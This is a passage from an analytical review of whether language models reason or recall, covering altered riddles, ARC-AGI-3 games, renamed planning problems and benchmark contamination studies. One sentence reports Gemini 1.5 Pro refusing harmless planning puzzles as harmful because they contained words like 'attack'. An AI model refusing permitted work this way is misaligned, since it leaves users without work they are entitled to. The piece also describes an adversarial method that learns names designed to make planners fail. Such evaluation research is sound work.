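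The comprehension check does not refute them. Solving the example takes about eight steps along the alphabet: three to check that "x y l k" is in order, one for the change, three to check "l k w b", and one to find the answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would pass most single-step checks but get all eight right only 66% of the time.

The code experiment shows that GPT-4 could identify the rule. The computer ran the program, but the model had to decide what the program should do, and it worked out that the last letter moves one place even though the alphabet was unfamiliar. The experiment does not support the original claim of human-like performance, because people managed the reordered alphabets without a computer. Moving along a list is also one of the most common operations in programming, so using code may have made the unfamiliar problem familiar again. Lewis and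 Mitchell's result still holds for what these models could do unaided.

### When the famous answer is wrong

A more direct way to detect recall is to alter a well-known problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong. In an old riddle, a boy and his father have a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the altered riddle describes the surgeon as the boy's father, the answer is in the text, and a model that still answers "his mother" contradicts it.

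Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected elementary-school problems and changed a phrase in each so that the usual solution no longer applied. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, could lose up to 60% of their performance on the changed problems.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count features in altered pictures. These included Adidas logos with four stripes instead of three, animals with an extra leg, and modified chess boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about the unaltered logos and animals, but averaged only 17% accuracy when counting across the altered images. Roughly three-quarters of their wrong answers would have been right for the familiar version.

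That last figure is stronger evidence of reliance on memory than the low accuracy is. A model that perceives images poorly will also miscount a dog's legs, but its wrong answers should vary. Suppose that when such a model miscounts, it says "four" one time in five, while a model relying on memory says it nine times in ten. At these made-up rates, each wrong "four" makes reliance on memory 4.5 times more likely relative to poor perception, and each other wrong answer makes it eight times less likely.

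How strongly the usual answer suggests recall depends on how often a model would give it by accident. Four is next to five, so a model that miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog may well say "four". A good control is to ask the model to count five similar parts on an object that has no usual number of them. If it says "four" just as often there, its answer about the dog is not evidence of recall. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests that surroundings typical of the subject had been prompting the usual answer.

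A model might also give the famous answer because it treats the change as a mistake, much as someone who hears a garbled version of the surgeon riddle may answer the riddle the speaker meant. This is a serious objection for text puzzles, where a single changed phrase looks like a typing error, but researchers can address it by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. The objection is weaker for the images. When Vo and colleagues told the models to rely only on what the picture showed, or to check their answers, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

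A model that answers "his mother" is recalling a particular riddle it has memorised, while one that gives every dog four legs is applying background knowledge that is nearly always right. Neither kind of recall showed up much in *MemoReason*, but its fictional articles stated the new facts in plain text, and few of those facts concerned anything as well known as how many legs a dog has.

### Games that come without rules

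A task with one changed rule is still mostly familiar, so a stricter test is to invent all the rules and tell the model none of them. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose in March 2026. The test has 135 hand-made games, each with several levels. At every turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. It has to find out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

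At least two people without special training solved each game. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline, though a typical person would not necessarily complete them all. A model that reaches the goal after many wasted moves earns very little, so a model with a low score may still have completed some levels.

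The first results were very low. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize used coding models to compare 160 recorded games, and the players' reasoning during them, with written solutions, then checked the findings by hand. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern shown in the corner, and it scored zero.

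Many of the mistakes resembled giving the famous answer to an altered riddle. Both models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply. Since the games were new, the models were misapplying background knowledge rather than recalling a memorised solution. A chance success could also hurt later play. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

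Scores then rose within months, as the table shows. The third column gives results with the foundation's standard software, and the fourth with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard software | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
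| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra described the games to itself as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. Opus 4.7 had failed to do something similar with the paint.

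### Forgetting the rules and failing to find them

The gap between the last two columns of the table first caused an argument in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI was puzzled that it did so badly at simple puzzle games. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older parts of the game when the record grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the painting game. No leading model had got past the first level with the standard software.

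ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company so that the comparison is fair. That is a good reason to keep the standard score, and the foundation will now publish both results side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But the higher score is better evidence of whether a model can reason when it has nothing to recall. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a change that taught it nothing about the games. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model that loses its reasoning after each move may have to work out the same rule again.

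This is similar to the result with GPT-4 and the reordered alphabets, where code handled the bookkeeping. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of help in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. It reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. That score isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers used the published games and, when a game went badly, ran it again with the stronger model and kept the better score.

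Near-perfect scores on hidden games rule out recall of those particular games, but not practice on similar ones. Developers have been able to study the published games since March, and by September they could have trained models on many games like them. The jump from under 1% to 100% therefore reflects an unknown mix of growing familiarity with the format, better software and better reasoning. Even so, such practice would have to produce a skill that works on games with different rules, which is more than the 2023 models showed in moving from base 10 to base 9.

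Scores have also risen on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, which has no interactive play. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Faisal reports that the winning score in the yearly competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### A game that nobody outside may see

Developers can still prepare for a test with hidden levels if its format is public. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) hides the game itself. The research group released the test in July 2026 with 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program plays random games to a midway point and keeps the positions that have a single best move. The model reads each position as text and submits a move, which counts as correct only if it matches the answer key. Epoch AI does not publish the positions,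 the instructions, or the models' replies.

This secrecy makes it hard to train a model for the test, but unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test is based on a well-known game, so a model can still use a good deal of background knowledge. How much it can use depends on how far the variant departs from the original, which outsiders cannot judge. Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles is the obvious comparison because it has a similar setup and uses a known game. A model that did much worse on the mystery game might have been relying on its knowledge of chess, or the mystery game might be harder. Scores from people who were new to both games would help to distinguish these explanations, but Epoch AI gives no human baseline for the mystery game.

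## Can models solve a problem when its names mean nothing?

In early 2026, the strongest models could usually solve a planning problem even after researchers replaced every name in it with a random string, which the models of 2023 could almost never do. Most models still lose some accuracy, though, and models that do fairly well with random names can fail when the names are designed to mislead.

Obfuscating the names in a problem removes only what those names would have suggested. The model can still see all the rules, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 hide theirs. The usual method also still works, unlike in base-9 arithmetic, so a model that follows the stated rules should do as well as it did with the original names.

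### A planning task in disguise

A planning task consists of an initial state, a list of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. In the classic example, Blocksworld, a single hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time.

The table shows three versions of one action, picking up block A. The misleading names are from Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld, as listed in Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024), *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. The random strings are only an illustration.

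| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up A | attack A | vqz7 A |
| Must be true beforehand | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony | hh2r A, owx5 A, t9kd |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding A | pain A | bm4e A |
| Stops being true | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony | hh2r A, owx5 A, t9kd |

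Suppose blocks A and B are both on the table and the goal is to have A on B. The plan has two steps, "pick up A" and "stack A on B". In Mystery Blocksworld, the same steps are "attack A" and "overcome A B". A program called VAL can check either plan by testing the conditions of each action, updating the facts, and comparing the final state with the goal. Conventional planning programs search through possible sequences of actions and treat names as arbitrary labels, so the renaming makes no difference to them.

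Misleading names are real words with the wrong associations, which a model has to ignore. Random strings have no associations, but they break into more tokens and are easier to mix up. Both kinds of disguise are older than language models. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces them to a transport puzzle by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares Mystery Blocksworld to the wug test. The comparison is loose because Mystery Blocksworld renames a task that models know well, whereas a wug is a new creature.

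### Why researchers concluded that models could not plan

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% under the ordinary names, 4.3% under the misleading ones and 2% under random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's set of planning tests, attributes GPT-4's success under the ordinary names to pattern matching, since real reasoning should still work when the names change. People did much better than the models on ordinary Blocksworld, and the group concluded that language models cannot plan on their own even in such a simple setting. But the people saw only the ordinary names, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse they would have done with the names changed.

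Other results from the period supported this conclusion. Huang and colleagues tested a model trained specifically on planning problems, and it solved none of the disguised ones. It tended to write actions from ordinary Blocksworld instead of using the new names, much as a model may answer "his mother" to an altered surgeon riddle. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4 still solved only 10% when given a key that translated the misleading names back into ordinary ones, so decoding the names can't have been its only difficulty.

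Misleading names can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused Mystery Blocksworld requests as harmful, presumably because they contained words such as "attack" and "pain".

The 2024 study also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. It received no worked example. Without one, none of the earlier models in the study had solved even 1% of the problems with misleading names. The researchers added the random strings in case the misleading version had got into the training data. They also changed the prompt format, so the lower score on random strings may not be due to the names alone. The model took an average of 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names, 83 with misleading names and 111 with random strings.

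### A test with 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models). They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, or types of task, from a 2023 competition between planning programs. The 600 older Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

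Each model received a formal description of the problem and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The researchers then repeated the test after replacing the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings. For comparison, they gave three conventional planning programs up to 30 minutes per problem. Of the 360 problems, Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar solved 227 and LAMA solved 204.

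| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Familiarity gap (points) | Fall in number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

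Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planning programs when the names were ordinary and came within three problems of the best program when the names were random. The 2023 conclusion therefore applies only to the models of that time. The planning programs still use far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same familiarity gap, but GPT-4.1's score fell to zero when the names were random. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with ordinary names, but DeepSeek-R1's score fell more than three times as much with random ones. So a model's score on ordinary problems is a poor guide to how much it depends on the names.

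When the names were random, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens (the text a model produces before answering), sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues interpret this as extra effort to make up for the missing meanings. With ordinary names, a model can guess that a hand holding one block cannot pick up another, while with random strings it has to go back to the definitions. But part of the increase may come from the strings themselves, because each takes several tokens to write, which makes the same reasoning longer. A model that runs out of tokens may then fail a problem it was solving correctly.

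### Recognising a problem behind its disguise

Corrêa and colleagues also looked for signs in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning that it had recognised the renamed domains. It regularly identified four of the eight from their rules alone, but never identified the other four. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every name was a random string.

| Domain | Task | Recognised | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
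|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their targets | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with vehicles | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | No | 36 | 35 |
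| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | No | 45 | 44 |

With random strings for names, Gemini solved seven fewer problems both in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in those it didn't (134, down from 141). If its success depended on recognising the domain, most of the losses should have been in the domains it didn't recognise. The comparison is rough, because the domains differ in difficulty and the model had only one attempt at each problem. In Transport, it did better with random strings, probably by chance.

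The reasoning text may also be incomplete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Gemini could have recognised Rovers without the summary showing it, or without writing it down at all.

To recognise Sokoban in disguise, the model has to notice that the conditions and effects of the unnamed actions fit together in the same way as those of a puzzle it knows. It can't do this by matching words, because no familiar names are left, or by recalling a memorised answer, because the problems were new. This resembles the reasoning by analogy that Webb and his co-authors tested with letter strings. But once the model has made the connection, it can recall background knowledge about the puzzle. In Blocksworld, for instance, Gemini often used the well-known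 strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks.

Recognition therefore counts as success when testing whether a model can apply what it knows to a problem in unfamiliar terms. But results on the recognised domains are weak evidence about whether the model could plan under rules that nobody has written down before. Results on the other four domains are somewhat better evidence, but those domains also come from a public competition. Only new rules can test this properly, so the results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence.

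Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind made Blocksworld harder to recognise by changing more than its names. They turned it into a puzzle about a network of points joined by arrows, in which the table becomes a central point and each tower a branch. Across three sets totalling 124 problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 in the blocks version and 41 in the network version, though not always the same ones. This shows that it did not depend on the idea of blocks and towers. However, the network version still used meaningful words such as "leaf", "parent" and "attach", and branching structures are common in programming, so the new vocabulary was also familiar to the model.

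### Names designed to mislead

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to invent new names for planning tasks, rewarding it when DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve the renamed problem. They then tested the names on other models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's names. In a simple task of fetching a key and unlocking a door, the figures were 83%, 73% and 14%.

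The researchers also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each designed name meant. It got most of them right, and it usually solved the problem when given it again in its own translation. It did much better here than GPT-4, which had gained little from a ready-made key. DeepSeek-R1 could decode the names and it could plan, but it often failed on the disguised problems, which required it to do both at once.

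The attacking model had learned to find names that cause failures, so these figures show how bad the effect can get, not how a model would cope with ordinary unfamiliar names. Feedback helped a good deal. DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with the designed names when it could revise its plan after a checker pointed out the errors.

### Arithmetic under other names

Researchers have disguised other material too, including linguistics puzzles and mathematical proofs. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, used the Natural Number Game, in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic from a few assumptions. They write the proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Li replaced more and more of the characters in the names of definitions, operations and theorems, until the names were completely random. Five models attempted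 each of the 68 problems five times at every level of disguise.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general-purpose models, became significantly less accurate. Accuracy did not change significantly for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models. All five took longer to answer.

The results don't rule out an effect of the disguise on the reasoning models' accuracy. For GPT-5, differences as large as the ones Li found would arise by chance about 9% of the time, not far from the usual threshold of 5%. The longer response times may reflect harder thinking, but random names also take longer to write out.

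The renaming left the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could in principle have recognised it. Proof commands also kept their names, and one of them, "induction", hints at objects built up step by step, as whole numbers are. But Li found no model that translated the names back or mentioned the standard theory of arithmetic. Models sometimes did worse with partly scrambled names than with completely random ones, perhaps because the remaining fragments were misleading. *MemoReason* found a similar dip when only some of the facts in a document were invented.

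Replacing the names with meaningless strings reduced the number of problems GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved by a quarter or more in the planning test, but by little or nothing in this one. A likely reason is that a plan with hundreds of steps offers far more chances to confuse two strings than a short proof does.

### Did the rewriting make the problems harder?

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, found large drops in accuracy even for reasoning models. They rewrote four kinds of puzzles in ways meant to preserve the logic, to make a test of 1,108 questions. Without worked examples, accuracy fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. They conclude that current models rely heavily on surface patterns instead of understanding.

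| Kind of puzzle | Original wording | Rewritten version | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Humans are mammals | It is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal | 98% → 56% |
| Family relations | A is B's brother | A is the husband of B's sister-in-law | 52% → 46% |
| Number series | 4 | "Mars", the number 403, or a 32-character code | 77% → 60% |
| Directions | 5 km north, 3 km east | 6 km north, 4 east, 6 south, 3 east, 4 west, 5 north | 64% → 44% |

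These changes go well beyond new names. The rewritten route ends in the same place, but has six legs instead of two. Rewriting also adds steps to the family puzzles, and a second level of rewriting adds more. As with the reordered alphabets, a model may fail just because there are more steps to get right.

Some of the rewritten statements don't mean the same as the originals. The husband of B's sister-in-law may be B's brother, but he may also be married to the sister of B's wife. The rewritten logic statement implies that all humans are mammals, but also that something exists that is not an animal. Two people checked every pair of questions for equivalence but evidently accepted such cases.

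The number puzzles are flawed in a different way, because the version with 32-character codes rewards memorisation, which the researchers wanted to rule out. The codes come from MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a random-looking string and is designed to be hard to reverse. Without a computer, the practical way to decode the string for 4 is to have seen it before.

Borah and colleagues report that human testers scored up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten questions. This suggests that people can answer both versions, but not that the two are equally hard. Scores near 100% leave almost no room for a difference in accuracy, and people may just take longer on harder questions.

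A planning task avoids most of these problems because renaming leaves the shortest plan unchanged. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, changing only the share of action and property names replaced with meaningless ones. It solved 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. With so few problems the figures are imprecise, but longer chains of reasoning cannot explain the drop. Qwen may have relied on what the names meant, or it may have lost track of the awkward new ones, and renaming alone cannot show which.

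## Can invented variants show that a benchmark was in the training data?

Invented variants can show that a model does better on a public test than on new questions of the same kind. They are much weaker evidence that the public questions were in its training data, because other kinds of exposure and small differences in difficulty can produce the same gap.

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers usually use to compare models, have been on the internet for years. If a model scores higher on a public benchmark than on fresh questions of equal difficulty, exposure during training is a likely cause. The training data may have included the test questions themselves, which is contamination in the strict sense. But developers can also produce this gap without training on any test questions, either by training the model on imitations of them or by making several versions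 of the model and releasing the one with the best benchmark score.

Similar scores on the benchmark and the invented variants don't prove that the benchmark was absent from the training data either. A model that can solve the problems without recalling the answers will do well on both sets, even if it has seen the benchmark.

### A private match for a public test

Much of this research concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a private set of problems made to match GSM8K.

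Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The answers still tended to be slightly larger than in GSM8K, so the researchers discarded more problems until the two sets matched, which left 1,205.

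Several checks suggested that the new set was no harder. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets. The last two checks are fairly weak. Fourteen people are too few to reveal a modest difference in difficulty, and models that old fail most school problems, so their scores could not have dropped much on a harder set.

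Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed a drop, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or none. If the new problems had simply been harder, models of similar ability should all have lost about the same amount, so this contrast is better evidence against that explanation than the checks on difficulty.

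Even the models with large drops could do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

To find out whether GSM8K itself was in the models' training data, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K questions. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K questions also tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

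Contamination does not always produce a gap, and a gap can arise without it. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, although their training data, which is public, contains a few GSM8K problems. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded its steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grades passed on information about the correct solutions.

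Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap. The company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test.

### From 100 questions to 5,000

Writing new problems by hand is slow, and each can be used only once if it becomes public. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates that a program can fill in repeatedly. In one original question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube must hold 14 balls. The program can change the name, the relative and all the numbers, as long as the sum still works.

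The researchers made 50 variants of each question, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. The table shows the six models whose results they plotted in most detail. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the spread that chance alone would produce if every answer were independent and had the same probability of being correct.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on variants | Spread between sets (standard deviation) | Spread expected by chance |
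|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 2.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |

Llama3-8b-instruct did slightly better on the variants and every other model did worse, although Mirzadeh and colleagues report that all of them did worse. They suggest contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also found that changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a model that has stored the answer 14 will still be right if Sophie becomes Maria, but wrong if the number of blocks changes. Trouble with arithmetic would also produce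 it. Counting how often wrong answers repeat the original one, as *MemoReason* did, would help to separate the two explanations.

Accuracy fell further when the researchers added conditions to a question, such as a second price reduction during a long phone call. The scores also varied more from set to set, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were matching patterns and that this worked less well on the harder questions. But on 100 questions, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2 points at 95% accuracy and 5 points at 60%, so the lower scores explain the extra variation.

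From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. That goes much further than a claim of contamination, and the main comparison does not support it. Gemma2's drop from 87.0% to 79.1% may show that training had inflated the first figure, but the model still got 79.1% of the new questions right, which it cannot have done by recalling stored answers.

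### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

Researchers need to know whether a drop could be chance before they explain it. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so a score of 88 is consistent with a true success rate between about 80% and 93%. Phi-3.5-mini's average of 82.1% on the variants is within that range. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

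Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, tested each of the 25 models separately, using the published averages. Three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and for the other 21 the difference could have been chance. When they compared groups of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

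They had to treat all the answers as independent because they did not have the results for individual questions. This is a problem because variants of one question share its wording, steps and traps. If a model solves all 50 variants of 80 templates and none of the variants of the other 20, it has 4,000 correct answers out of 5,000. If those answers were independent, the margin of error around its 80% score would be about 1 point either way. But the model's result on one variant of a template determines its results on the other 49, so the effective sample size is 100 and the margin is about 8 points.

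The scores in the table also vary less than chance would suggest because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates. A template that a model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variation between sets.

A mixed model is a statistical method for data of this kind. (The word "model" here means a set of equations fitted to the results.) It gives every template its own baseline difficulty and then estimates a single change that applies when a question is a variant:

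log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + change for being a variant

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If the change halves the odds, accuracy falls from 90% to about 82% on an easy template (odds of 9 become 4.5) and from 50% to 33% on a harder one. The method compares each original with its own variants, so differences in difficulty between templates don't hide the effect of the rewriting, and 50 variants of one template don't count as 50 independent results.

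Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this method to 20 of the 25 models, all 20 of them open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). They ran the questions again and analysed each answer individually. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 2,000 random samples of 100 templates, allowing repeats within each sample and keeping each template's variants together. They counted a change as significant if it had the same direction in nearly all of these samples.

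The re-evaluation undermines the claim of a consistent decline, because only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Some of those eight changes are probably real, since 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce only about one false positive on average if no model had changed. But the re-evaluation doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with just 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points.

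### The variants had larger numbers

The template made from the question about Sophie cannot generate the original question. It draws the total from between 100 and 500, but the original total is 62, and it draws the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, but the original answer is 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K because they wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic.

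Długosz and colleagues measure how large the numbers in a question are by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. A number's logarithm grows by one each time the number becomes ten times larger, so the sum roughly tracks the total number of digits. The second column below uses numbers that the template allows, and its answer is 120.

| | Original question | Possible variant |
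|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 (logarithm 1.49) | 47 (1.67) |
| Stuffed animals | 8 (0.90) | 58 (1.76) |
| Stacking rings | 9 (0.95) | 36 (1.56) |
| Total | 62 (1.79) | 261 (2.42) |
| Sum of logarithms | 5.14 | 7.41 |

Both versions need two additions and a subtraction, but the variant has more digits and so more chances for a carrying error. The difference in number size is smaller across the whole dataset than in this example. Długosz and colleagues compared the share of numbers below any given size in the two sets, and the largest difference was 12 percentage points. The sets contain so many numbers that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

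Ivanova and colleagues had already estimated the effect of larger numbers on a score. They gave two models plain addition problems, measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and applied the results to Sophie's template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that fit the original question. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't represent all 100, but the example shows that a model could choose every step correctly and still do worse on the variants because of arithmetic errors.

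When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their mixed model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. This suggests that larger numbers explain some of the decline. It doesn't show that they explain all of it for those four, because variants tend to have larger numbers and the method cannot cleanly separate the two effects. The loss of significance is also weak evidence because an effect can lose significance while its estimated size barely changes.

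The researchers also rewrote the eight worked examples that precede each question. Two versions used plain language, and two used short Python programs so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's decline remained with the plain-language examples but disappeared with the programs, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, larger numbers had little or no effect, and the change appeared only with the original examples. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for these two models' results was that the models were repeating patterns from training, but they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to the format could produce the same results.

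All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the confound can affect a test of any model. Anyone who changes the numbers in a problem has to check that the new numbers are no harder to calculate with.

### Details that should make no difference

The largest accuracy drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

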